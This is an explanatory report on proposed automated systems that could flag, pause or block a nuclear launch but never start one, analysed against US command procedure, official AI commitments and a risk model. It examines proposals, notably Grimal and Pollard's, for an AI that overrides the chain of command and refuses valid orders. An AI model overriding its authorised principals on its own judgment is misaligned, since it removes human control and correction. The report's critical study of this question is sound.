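# Automated systems that can delay or block nuclear use but never start it

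## What is a veto-only system, and where could it act between a warning and a launch?

A veto-only system is an automated system that can flag, pause, require reconfirmation of or block a nuclear launch, but cannot order or carry one out. Several writers have proposed using artificial intelligence (AI) for this role, mostly to guard against false warnings, which are reports of an incoming nuclear attack when there is none. No government has publicly put such an AI system into service. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US general Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to place AI directly in its launch procedures, though he thought this would become more likely as long as no agreement or norm limits it.

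Any veto would sit inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the system of sensors, networks, procedures and people that carries warnings up to a leader and orders down to the weapons. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in the American system, which grew piecemeal over decades. So "adding a veto" could mean quite different things depending on where in the chain it goes. Public accounts describe the American chain in some detail, but Berghofer (2025) points out in *Guarding the unthinkable* that states publish much less about the specifics of their safeguards.

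### Always and never

The American system must meet two competing demands. Its forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. People in the field call this the always/never requirement, and *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) gives the usual names for its two halves. Positive control is the assurance that the weapons will be available and will work when the president properly orders their use, and negative control is the assurance against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized launch or detonation. Some military texts use "positive control" differently. In the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter on weapon safety, it means secure custody and control of the weapon itself.

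Hays defines negative control narrowly, as the assurance that nobody can use the weapons without explicit presidential authorization. A president who orders a launch because of a false warning has given that authorization, so negative control has not failed under this definition. Berghofer's account of fail-safe measures does include mistaken use, the case most relevant to a veto.

The political scientist Peter Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, told a Senate committee that measures that strengthen positive control (weapons can be used when ordered) can weaken negative control (weapons are never used without authorization), or the reverse. Letting lower-ranking commanders launch on their own authority, for example, would make a disarming first strike harder to plan but an unauthorized launch easier. Feaver also distinguished a system that fails safe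 from one that fails "impotent". If adversaries believe that a clever first strike could leave the arsenal unusable, they have a reason to strike early in a crisis. Any veto strong enough to stop a launch has this problem, because it gives up some positive control to gain negative control.

In 1958 a US Air Force memorandum, which Berghofer quotes, set out an early procedure under which bombers on alert could take off but would not continue to their targets without a further, specific order. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after it fires, as Knight-Boyle notes in *All the King's Weapons*, a study of US launch authority, so a veto on missiles has to come before launch.

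### From a heat signal to a launch

Suppose another country fires long-range missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines, and ground stations pass the data to three places: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which handles warning; Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, which would send any launch order.

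The next warning comes from radar. Five large ground sites, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, can detect an intercontinental missile in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after its launch by Knight-Boyle's account. They provide the second source for dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines as drawing on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared sensors. Two sources are used because a fault peculiar to an infrared sensor should not also show up on radar. The rule shapes the assessment that officers give but does not constrain the president. Hays suggests that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president, and Knight-Boyle notes that a president short of time could order a launch before the radars have provided any information.

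Meanwhile, warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command initially tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real. Intelligence reports matter as well as sensor data, and an existing crisis with the apparent attacker makes a call to the president more likely. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear policy official on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that this confidence can be very high but there is almost no such thing as certainty.

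The conference then starts with advisers and duty officers, who try to confirm what is happening. More senior people join next, and finally the president, although in a massive surprise attack the president would probably join at once. Hays describes an escalating series of calls, first to assess a threat, then to manage a missile attack, and then to send orders. People can already stop the escalation at this stage, and they have done so at least once. In 1979, a training tape at NORAD caused a false warning, and the officers involved never moved from the threat assessment conference to the missile attack conference.

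When the president wants to discuss strike options, the call becomes a formal decision conference. The president may have less than ten minutes and can pick a prepared plan, ask for a new one or wait for more information. No one else has to agree to the order, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule it, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary of launch authority.

To give the order, the president reads a code from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". The code shows that the speaker is the president but does not itself launch anything. The Pentagon command center turns the president's choice into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted order of reportedly about 150 characters. The message contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that prove the message is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles.

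Crews compare the codes in the message with codes from their own safes. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, an account of a preserved Minuteman missile site, two officers then verify the message, take their keys from a locked box, read the characters aloud to each other and turn the keys in unison. A second launch center or an aircraft must add its vote. The warhead also has safety switches that open only for a particular pattern of electrical pulses, which lightning or a stray current will not reproduce, and many weapons have coded locks as well.

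### Four strengths of veto

The mildest veto is a flag, which warns people but leaves them free to carry on. A pause imposes a fixed delay, reconfirmation requires the president to give the order again, and a block stops the launch. An override is a human action that cancels a veto and lets the launch proceed. Designers would also have to decide who can use it and how long it takes.

These strengths do not all make sense at every point.

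| Point in the sequence | What the system could examine | Vetoes that could act there |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and radar data | Whether the tracks look like real missiles, and whether the two kinds of sensor agree | Flag |
| Assessment and conference | Whether the warning fits the intelligence and the wider situation | Flag, or a pause before talk of strike options |
| The president's order, at the command center | Whether the order rests on a warning still in doubt | Flag, pause, reconfirmation or block |
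| The message, at the crews | Whether the codes match and the order still stands | Pause, reconfirmation or block |
| The weapon | Whether the right codes and signals have arrived | Block |

Blocking at the warning stage, at the top of the table, would be a bad idea on almost any view. A warning only gives the president information, so a machine that could block it might hide a real attack as well as prevent a mistaken launch. Flagging the warning would be much less risky, because the people who see the flag can still look for more evidence.

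Missile crews have effectively no context for a launch order, Knight-Boyle explains. They do not know why the president issued it or whether an attack is under way, so if a veto-only system flagged the order, they could not resolve the doubt. To reconfirm the order, they would also need a working line back to the president, which an attack may have cut.

That makes the command center the natural place for a stronger veto, since the people there can see the warning data and talk to the president. Knight-Boyle similarly argues that human checks on an unlawful order depend on the senior officers at the command center and the head of Strategic Command, because they have enough information to question it. But no general or member of Congress can overrule a presidential launch order, so a block without an override would give a machine a power that they lack. If the president could override the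 block at once, it would do little more than require reconfirmation.

### Four things a veto might stop

How much a veto would add depends on which failure it is meant to prevent, and existing safeguards cover some failures far better than others.

An order might come from someone without authority, such as a rogue officer or an intruder in the network. Codes, two-person procedures and locks are meant to stop such an order from being carried out. Knight-Boyle rates the chance of a launch without any presidential order as extremely low, but warns that newer, more connected equipment will be more vulnerable to cyberattack than the old equipment.

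Faulty equipment might produce a command that no person gave. For warheads, the Department of Defense limits the probability of premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, before the arming signals arrive, and to one in a million per credible accident. Designers may not store the signal for human intent inside the weapon, so a person has to enter it. These limits on detonation do not cover the chance that a computer much earlier in the process reports an attack that is not happening.

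The president might also give an unlawful or reckless order with every code correct. Feaver distinguishes authentication, which checks where an order comes from, from legality, and says it is uncertain whether the chain of command would recognize a valid, authenticated order as also being legal. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. If the president raises the matter unprompted, with no attack on the way, officers at least have time to ask questions. To block such an order, an automated system would have to assess military necessity, proportionality and the distinction between military and civilian targets, and then overrule the president, which is much more contentious than rejecting a sensor warning.

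Finally, the president might order a launch in good faith because of a false warning. The authentication process would not catch this, because the right person would be giving the order with the right code over working equipment. The order may well look lawful too, given what the president believes. Knight-Boyle groups launches caused by miscalculation or misunderstanding with unlawful ones, as cases in which prevention depends on people. An extra check seems most useful here, but it would have to be a different kind of check from the existing ones.

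Comparing a code is easy to automate because the right answer is fixed in advance. There is no such answer to check against when judging whether a set of tracks is a real attack. A person or machine must infer it from imperfect sensors, with no record of a real nuclear missile attack to learn from and possibly with an adversary trying to deceive them. Hays sees potential uses for AI in both tasks. It might make warning data clearer, which would allow longer conferences among more people, and it might strengthen authentication and detect anomalies close to the weapon. He also warns that corrupted or deceived software near the arming mechanisms could introduce new weaknesses. Proposals for AI as a restraint mostly concern the warning, which is sensible because simple devices already handle codes well.

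Such an inference can be wrong in two ways. The system might fail to object to a launch based on a mistake (a missed veto), or object to a launch that the president has validly ordered in response to a real attack (a wrongful veto). Open questions include how often each would happen, whether the benefit of stopping mistaken launches would outweigh the harm of wrongful vetoes, and whether there is time for a pause at all. Officers might override the system out of habit, obey it when they should not, or start to treat its silence after examining an order as permission to proceed. A system that can only block launches today might not remain limited to that after decades of upgrades. An enemy might also learn to trigger a wrongful veto on purpose, or attack in the belief that it could.

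## Who has proposed machines that can only restrain, and do current rules allow them?

Very few people have proposed a machine that could stop a nuclear launch. More have proposed machines that would argue for restraint, screen the people who handle nuclear weapons, or abort conventional strikes. These proposals would give the machine very different amounts of authority, though all of them could be called "AI as a safeguard".

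### Arguing that the alarm is false

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposed an algorithm that would generate arguments, during an alert, that no attack is under way. He describes two kinds of stress on the people who receive a warning: they have too much information and too little time, and they fear starting a nuclear war by mistake. American warning centers already ease the first by sorting the data before it reaches senior officials, but faster sorting does little to ease the fear of a mistake. He quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the system leaves a decision-maker simply to endorse what the sensors report.

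His models are two officers from 1983. Leonard Perroots, an American general, recommended against raising US readiness when parts of the Soviet forces went on unusual alert during a NATO exercise. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, reported that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, although the system gave it the highest degree of certainty. Petrov later explained that people do not start a war with only five missiles, a judgment about enemy behavior that he could not have reached by checking the satellite. The algorithm would therefore test an alert from several angles besides the technical one and learn from past false alerts and warning-system failures.

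It would have no power to delay or block anything, so at most it would raise a flag.

Sankaran seems to describe two different tools, though. An algorithm that always argues for a false alarm would do so during a real attack too, so its objection would carry little information, even if it prompted useful questions. An algorithm that tests each alert and objects only to some would be more informative, but a leader may then take the lack of an objection as a sign that the attack is real. He appears to welcome this, since he hopes the system would reassure decision-makers that they are approving a justified course of action, but that reassurance would make some launches easier to approve, even though the tool was built for restraint.

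Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, raises a problem for any such test. The training tape that caused the 1979 false warning would have contained the data that sensors supply in a real attack, so an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified it as an attack. Someone had to use information from outside the sensors to recognize the error, and testing from several angles helps only if the algorithm has that information.

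### Refusing the order

The most explicit proposal for a machine that refuses orders comes from two international lawyers, Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*. Their AI would authenticate each order, then check whether the target is military, whether the harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain, and whether commanders have taken all practicable precautions. It would then compare the order with other treaties, national doctrine and the rules of engagement, and check for signs that the person giving it is acting out of revenge or self-preservation.

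If the order fails a check, the AI could refuse it in one of three ways, which correspond roughly to a flag, a reconfirmation and a block:

- "Passive refusal" tells the order-giver about the problem and lets them give a similar order.
- "Active refusal" rejects the order at once but still allows a similar one.
- "Preventative refusal" rejects the order and sets up safeguards against any repeat.

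The article is inconsistent about which kind of refusal should apply to a nuclear launch. Its test case is a war between two nuclear powers, in which a submarine commander receives a launch order and then loses all communications. For this case it prefers passive refusal, "a word of caution" that would assist the commander without discounting the commander's experience and rank. Its conclusion, however, says that the AI "could, would, and should abort a nuclear launch" if any red flags appear, and that it should be able to override the chain of command. Citing the article in support of machine refusal is therefore ambiguous unless the citation specifies which position is meant.

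They would place the check as high in the chain of command as possible, because once an order has gone out to several launch teams, one team might refuse while another fires. They consider building it into the "football", the briefcase of authorization equipment that accompanies the president.

Some of Grimal and Pollard's other suggestions would break the one-way limit. The briefcase might also hold pre-programmed strategic responses, to make decisions faster, and an AI might replace one of the two people who verify a launch order at each stage. Replacing a person would remove someone who might have refused and make the AI's agreement count towards launching, whereas adding an AI alongside both people would add another way to stop a launch. Grimal and Pollard also hold that people must follow an order if the AI finds no reason to intercept it.

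The design mostly guards against unlawful or malicious orders, and its checks are poorly suited to false warnings. They cover the law on how a state fights. The article deliberately leaves out the separate law on when a state may use force at all, which would raise the question of whether an attack is really happening. An order based on a false warning, such as one to strike missile silos, could therefore pass every check.

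### A short list of things not to hit

Proposals for conventional weapons are more modest. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue for "minimally-just AI", which could only suppress an attack that a person had ordered. People would choose the target as usual. The weapon's own sensors would then examine the target area, and if they detected an unexpected sign of protected status, such as a Red Cross symbol or a signal of surrender, the weapon would abort the strike and log the event.

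Minimally-just AI checks only for a short, hard-coded list of forbidden things. Its proponents contrast it with the "ethical governor", a prototype by Ronald Arkin that assesses each lethal action a robot proposes against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The governor has to reason about everything that is permissible, including whether an attack is proportionate, and they think that reasoning about so much from so many inputs leaves more room for fatal errors. Such a system could also ensure that a robot carries out lethal action that ethics requires, so it is not purely a restraint. Proponents of minimally-just AI accept that enemies might fake a protected symbol, but think the system is still justified.

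This may carry over only partly to nuclear weapons. The Red Cross emblem has a standard appearance, and developers can collect pictures of it in many conditions, whereas false warnings have no common mark. A guided missile also sees the target area after the human decision, so its sensors may detect something that the people involved did not know. A missile in its silo gains no new information about whether an attack on its own country is real. A wrongful abort in a conventional war usually loses one strike, while a wrongful veto of a nuclear launch could prevent a state from retaliating.

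The short list still seems worth keeping. A nuclear version might intervene only if exercise data were running on the live warning network, for instance, or if radars that should already have detected the missiles had detected none. Engineers could test rules like these far more easily than a general judgment about whether an order is sound, and some would not need AI. By this measure, Grimal and Pollard's proposal is much closer to the ethical governor, with its long list of legal and moral judgments, than to minimally-just AI.

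### Screening people, and checking the AI

Lin would use AI to strengthen negative control long before any alert. The Department of Defense continuously evaluates everyone who works with nuclear weapons for problems such as debt, drug misuse or security violations, and an AI could pick out items for a human to review. AI could also help control physical access, for example by recognizing the way an authorized person walks. Neither use has a role once a warning arrives.

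He also wants independent safeguards that can veto the AI itself. If an AI could cause an accidental launch, these safeguards should be able to detect the error and intervene.

His article lists conditions that make using AI in nuclear systems less risky. It helps if mistakes have small consequences, if companies are already developing something similar, if people have time to review the output, and if there is a clear ground truth to compare it with. It also helps if the rest of the system works without the AI, and if something independent can correct its worst failures. He does not apply the list to a launch veto, but a veto would do badly on the first four conditions. It could do well on the last two if designers kept it separate from the launch system and gave people a reliable override.

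### Why commanders would resist

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) suggests why states have built some nuclear safeguards much more readily than others. The essay uses nuclear command as a model for controlling future armies in which AI replaces most of the soldiers. It distinguishes three kinds of safeguard. "Integrity of command" ensures that forces act only on genuine orders. "Containment" limits how much of the force a single compromised part can reach. "Soundness of command" checks orders from the top, either by requiring more than one party to agree or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as legality.

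Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, because both protect their control from hackers and malfunctioning systems. Soundness checks constrain the commanders themselves and typically need their agreement, so commanders often resist them. Launch codes and locks are mostly integrity checks. A veto on an authentic presidential order is a soundness check, so on this account it would face the most resistance.

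Presidents may accept a veto aimed at false warnings more readily than this suggests. No president wants to launch because of a faulty sensor, so a check on the warning serves the president's own aims, while a check on legality may not. But this only applies to a veto that the president can lift, because a president who welcomes a second opinion might still refuse to be bound by it.

The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) similarly argues that political leaders in general would not give up the most important decision of their lives to an AI, or follow its advice against their own judgment. This is meant to show that AI will not get the power to launch, but it applies about equally to the power to block a launch. In China, for example, the chairman of the Central Military Commission has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and it is hard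 to see why anyone in that position would hand part of that authority to software.

### What the official texts cover

Governments seem to have written their commitments on AI and nuclear weapons with machines that launch in mind. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, Chris McGuire recalls suggesting at the White House in mid-2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. Defense officials found the idea odd, and the promise became policy more or less because they had bigger matters to deal with. McGuire did not want to keep AI out of all nuclear command, and expects it to be very useful for early warning. The worry was about who would launch the weapons. Probably nobody was thinking about a machine that blocks a launch, so whether the commitments allow one has to be judged from their wording.

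The main American texts are the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* and Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defense act. Lin quotes the British, French and Chinese statements. A newer presidential memorandum, dated June 5, 2026, covers military AI in general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). The table's last column is an interpretation, since none of these passages mentions machine refusal.

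| Text | Key words | Kind of text | Would it allow a block that nobody can override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British defense AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control" of the weapons "at all times" | Government strategy | No |
| Joint paper by the United States, Britain and France, July 2022 | "human control and involvement" in decisions "concerning" nuclear use | Political commitment | No |
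| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for decisions "to initiate and terminate" nuclear use | Policy of the Biden administration | Probably not |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Matching statements after a meeting | Arguably |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Statement of policy in a statute | Arguably |
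| US memorandum, June 2026 | AI must respect the chain of command | Presidential instruction to the Pentagon | Probably not |

The Nuclear Posture Review is the hardest to interpret. It commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to initiate and terminate nuclear use. A machine that blocks a launch without a human probably does not terminate nuclear use in the sense the drafters meant, because "terminate" most naturally means to end something that has begun, and a block acts before anyone has used a weapon.

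The word "executing" is the bigger obstacle. A machine that can stop a presidential launch order is critical to whether anyone executes it, and a block that nobody can lift leaves no human in the loop at that point. The wording allows a machine to demand reconfirmation, since the president must then act again. It would probably also allow a pause that a person could cut short. The word "informing" allows software to flag a doubtful warning for officers to assess, but not to hide the warning from them.

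The sentence closes a paragraph about unintended escalation, which describes American safeguards against misinformed, accidental or unauthorized launch. Someone could argue that an automatic block serves the same purpose, but the sentence begins "In all cases", which makes an exception difficult to justify.

A lot depends on what "in the loop" means, and Lin considers the phrase too vague. He imagines a fully automated chain from the satellites to a high-confidence recommendation. This would technically satisfy the phrase as long as a national leader made the final decision. By that standard, an automated block with a single human override would also satisfy it.

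The British text and the joint paper promise control, which is stronger than involvement. If a machine irrevocably blocks a leader's order, the leader is still involved but no longer in control. The word "concerning" in the joint paper is broad enough to cover decisions to hold back as well as decisions to launch. Both texts leave room for flags, and for stronger vetoes that a leader can override.

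The Biden-Xi statement comes closest to barring only machine initiation, because it is about the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a veto-only system never makes that decision. AI Frontiers interprets it as a commitment never to give AI the authority to initiate a launch. The statement could also be interpreted as barring veto-only systems, since a president who cannot carry out a decision hardly controls it, but that probably reads too much into one short sentence.

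Under section 1638, AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the functioning of weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decisions. A machine veto is consistent with that last principle because it would only add a condition, and people would still have to take every step towards a launch. A veto at the missile crews' end could still conflict with the section, because a machine that rejected genuine messages would compromise the checking of messages. Encode, which helped to develop the section, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as permitting AI in early warning and communications while final authorization stays with people. A system that flags doubtful warnings fits that description, but one that blocks a launch without a human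 override does not, because its decision to block would be final.

Shanahan also quotes the official American definition, from older doctrine, of nuclear command and control as the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, and lists "assured" and "timely" among its requirements. A block with no override conflicts with the president's authority, and even a short pause would have to meet the "timely" requirement.

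### Which texts still hold

The Nuclear Posture Review came from a previous administration, but its promise on AI still seems to apply. Pranay Vaddi, the other former official in the ChinaTalk interview, cites a Pentagon spokesperson's 2026 statement that the department still requires a human in the loop for any decision to employ nuclear weapons. As Vaddi relays it, the statement does not mention terminating their use. If that wording is now the working policy, the question about "terminate" matters less, but a spokesperson's remark is weak evidence that the policy's meaning has changed.

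Section 1638 is enacted law, but its heading is a "sense of Congress", it uses the verb "should", and it sets no penalty. Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the White House, thinks it goes further than the other American texts because "positive human actions" might apply to a regional commander carrying out an order as well as to the president giving it. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to the position Biden and Xi had taken, but their statement has no legal force. Vaddi would not call the statement an agreement, but he counts it as a success that the same sentence appeared in both countries' accounts of the meeting.

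The June 2026 memorandum may matter most for a strong veto. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, which ran out in early September, to update its directive on autonomy in weapon systems so that AI respects operational authorities and the chain of command. A machine that refuses a valid presidential order would be difficult to reconcile with that requirement, but one that asks the president to confirm would be much easier because it leaves the president's authority intact.

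International rules are still incomplete. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, and that Russian opposition weakened the outcome. The talks covered autonomous weapons in general, not nuclear command. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) describes human authority over nuclear launches as a broad political principle that cooperative agreements must still turn into operational safeguards.

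An agreement that let machines veto launches but banned them from starting one would also be hard to verify. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but Lin points out that inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing unless they see the code it is running, and a state could easily disguise that code's purpose. Even if a government truthfully announced that its system could only block launches, its rivals would have little evidence beyond the announcement.

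## How does a veto change the odds of a mistaken launch and of a failed valid order?

A veto makes a mistaken launch less likely, but it also makes a valid order more likely to fail. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) analyzes American launch policy as a similar trade-off. For each of four policies, from launching on warning to waiting for impact, it calculates the probability of an accidental strike and the probability of being unable to respond. The same two probabilities can be calculated for a launch system with a veto.

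Suppose a launch goes ahead only if the commander orders it and the system lets it pass. Four probabilities then matter:

- *h* is the chance that the commander orders a launch on a false warning.
- *g* is the chance that the commander orders a launch in a real attack.
- *v* is the chance that the system vetoes a launch when the warning is false.
- *w* is the chance that the system vetoes a launch when the attack is real.

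The chance of a mistaken launch, given a false warning, is *h*(1 − *v*). The chance of valid retaliation, given a real attack, is *g*(1 − *w*).

As an illustration with invented numbers, let *h* = 0.02, *g* = 0.9, *v* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.05. The veto reduces the chance of a mistaken launch from 0.02 to 0.002 and the chance of valid retaliation from 0.9 to 0.855. Whether this is a good trade also depends on how often each kind of warning occurs and how much harm each error does.

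### When the veto is worth having

Let *F* be the number of false warnings a year and *R* the number of real attacks. Let *M* be the harm from a mistaken launch and *N* the harm from wrongly vetoing a valid one. Each year the veto prevents an expected harm of *FhvM* and causes an expected harm of *RgwN*. It is worth having if the first is larger, which means that

(*F*/*R*) × (*M*/*N*) > *gw*/(*hv*).

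With the illustrative numbers, the right-hand side is 0.045/0.018, or 2.5. If a mistaken launch and a wrongful veto are equally bad, the inequality requires more than 2.5 false warnings for every real attack. If a mistaken launch is ten times as bad, it requires more than one false warning for every four real attacks.

*F* and *h* have to refer to the same kind of warning. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that between 1977 and 1983 American officers held 43 to 255 conferences a year about possible missile launches, but at most two a year reached the threat assessment stage. Counting every minor alert makes *F* large and *h* tiny. The important quantity is their product, the yearly rate of mistaken launches without a veto.

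Barrett and colleagues estimated this rate for the United States and Russia together. They multiplied the frequency of false alarms by the chance that each would reach a leader and the chance that the leader would launch, and ran the calculation 10,000 times with different inputs. The median was 0.009 a year, and 90% of the results fell between 0.0002 and 0.07.

If both countries installed the illustrative veto, there would be about 0.008 fewer mistaken launches a year at the median estimate. If a wrongful veto did as much harm as a mistaken launch, wrongful vetoes would cancel this benefit only if one or the other country suffered a real attack every five or six years. At the low end of the range, one real attack every 250 years would cancel it. Neither country has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so the veto looks good on these numbers unless wrongful vetoes are much more harmful than mistaken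 launches, or real attacks are much more likely than history suggests. People mostly disagree about these two inputs.

They disagree about *N* because they disagree about what retaliation is for. If retaliation after a real attack would mostly kill people without saving anyone, *N* could be close to zero, or even negative. If a prompt launch would destroy weapons that the attacker had not yet fired, *N* could be large. *N* also depends on which weapons survive the attack, since a country whose submarines can still retaliate the next day has lost only a prompt response. *M* is uncertain too. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, note in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) that researchers understand immediate deaths and injuries much better than fires, climate effects, or social and political consequences.

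A low probability of a mistaken launch or a real attack does not settle whether a veto is worth having. In the model that *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) applies to Pearl Harbor, a warning about Oahu made sense even though an attack there was unlikely, because the consequences of missing an attack would have been so severe. Supporters of a veto can make the same argument about mistaken launches, and opponents can make it about real attacks.

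The frequency of real attack, *R*, is harder to estimate because the veto might change it. If an adversary believed that a machine might block retaliation, *R* could rise. Suppose a real attack is as harmful as a mistaken launch. An increase of 0.008 in the yearly chance of a real attack would then cancel the veto's whole benefit at the median estimate, and an increase of about 0.00018 would cancel it at the low end. Nobody can measure the chance of a nuclear attack nearly that precisely. A small loss of deterrence could therefore matter much more than the wrongful vetoes themselves.

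### Approval in series

Economists have studied the same structure in organizations. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) start from the fact that people sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones. If several people must each approve a project in turn, the organization accepts fewer bad projects, but also fewer good ones, than it would if any one of them could approve it.

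In a 1985 draft, Sah and Stiglitz worked out when requiring every reviewer to approve a project is better than letting any one reviewer approve it. With two reviewers, the rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so the choice depends on whether projects with mixed reviews are worth doing on average. For a veto, a mixed review is an order that the commander gives and the system rejects. If false warnings were ten times as common as real attacks, 80% of the orders the illustrative system rejected would rest on false warnings. If the two were equally common, 29% would. So with fixed error rates, a veto is more useful when false warnings greatly outnumber real attacks.

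Sah and Stiglitz also consider reviewers who choose their own standards. Reviewers in series are then less strict, since each knows that someone else will check. A commander with a veto system might also order launches more readily, which would raise *h*. In the example, *h* would have to rise tenfold, to 0.2, before mistaken launches became as common as without the veto.

Requiring everyone's approval gives the same results as letting anyone veto, as long as the parties can communicate without difficulty. But under a veto rule, a party that objects has to tell the others, so if an attack cuts the link to a veto-only system, no objection arrives and the launch can proceed. If the launch needed the system's approval, a cut link would block it. Suppose the link failed in a tenth of real attacks. The chance that the system blocks a valid order, *w*, would rise from 0.05 to 0.145 under the approval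 rule and fall to 0.045 under the veto rule. The veto rule therefore protects retaliation better, though a broken link also removes the system's protection against a false warning.

### When the same mistake fools both

The calculation so far assumes that the system is equally likely to catch any false warning. But the commander already rejects most false warnings, so the veto matters only for the few that are convincing enough to produce an order, and the system may well miss these too. *v* should therefore be the chance of a veto given that the commander has ordered a launch on a false warning.

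A common-cause failure is one fault or deception that defeats two safeguards at once because they share data, parts or assumptions. If half of the warnings that fool the commander also fool the system, the system can catch only the other half, and *v* falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The chance of a mistaken launch then rises from 0.002 to 0.011, and the threshold at which the veto is worth having doubles from 2.5 to 5.

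Making the system more accurate in general would barely help here. Even if it caught every warning in the other half, the chance of a mistaken launch would still be 0.01. Reducing the overlap from a half to a quarter would lower that chance to 0.0065.

Overlap may also lower *w* for the orders that commanders actually give, because evidence of a real attack that is clear enough to convince the commander will often satisfy the system too. If *w* also halved, the threshold would return to 2.5, though the veto would still miss more than half of the mistaken launches.

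The 1979 training tape is one example of a common cause, and a crisis can produce another. The appendix to the 2013 study by Barrett and colleagues quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD weighed warnings during the Cold War. NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about the likelihood of an attack, and any two of these were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to reach high confidence. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack.

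These procedures may have changed since then. But if a veto system used the same intelligence in the same way, it would become more likely to accept a false warning just when the commander did too. Designers could leave that intelligence out, though a system with less information might also veto more valid orders.

### How a flag or a pause differs from a block

A block with no override fits the model exactly. With weaker vetoes, people decide whether an objection stops the launch. Let *a* be the chance that it does when the warning is false, and *b* the chance that it does when the attack is real. For a block, both are 1. The chance of a mistaken launch becomes *h*(1 − *va*), the chance of valid retaliation becomes *g*(1 − *wb*), and the threshold becomes *gwb*/(*hva*).

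If the commander withdraws 80% of the mistaken orders that are flagged but only 40% of the valid ones, the chance of a mistaken launch is 0.0056 and the chance of valid retaliation is 0.882. The flag stops fewer mistakes than the block, but its threshold is only 1.25, so it is worth having in more circumstances. This advantage depends entirely on commanders being better than chance at telling correct flags from incorrect ones. If they withdrew flagged orders equally often in both cases, the flag would work like a weaker block, with the same threshold of 2.5.

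Reconfirmation may do worse than a flag on both counts. A president who found a warning convincing a minute ago will probably repeat the order unless new information arrives, which makes *a* small. In a severe attack, *b* could be large because it includes every case in which the president has died or lost contact.

A pause helps only if someone discovers the error before the pause ends. Barrett and colleagues assume that officers resolve routine alerts in about 3.5 minutes on average, and that the chance that an alert is still unresolved after *t* minutes is *e*^(−*t*/3.5). On this assumption, a three-minute pause would expose about 58% of false warnings, and the chance of a mistaken launch would be just under 0.01. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the quick checks that resolve most alerts have already missed any false warning that leads to a presidential order. In a real attack,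 *b* is the chance that the pause lasts beyond the last moment for launching.

### A numerical limit on accidental launch

If designers can estimate how likely each safeguard is to fail, governments could in principle limit the total risk. In the War on the Rocks article *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that countries agree to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below a set level, such as 1 in 10,000,000 a year. They argue that promises of human control create a false sense of security, since people can still act on bad data.

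The model comes from civil nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark in 1986 of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. A limit like this specifies the result and lets designers decide how to achieve it.

Analysts would check a command system against the limit by drawing an event tree. The tree might start with an AI that hallucinates threat data, then branch according to whether a redundant system corrects the data and whether operators check the source. A veto would add another branch. The analysts would multiply the chances that each safeguard fails, add up the results for all possible starting events and compare the total with the limit.

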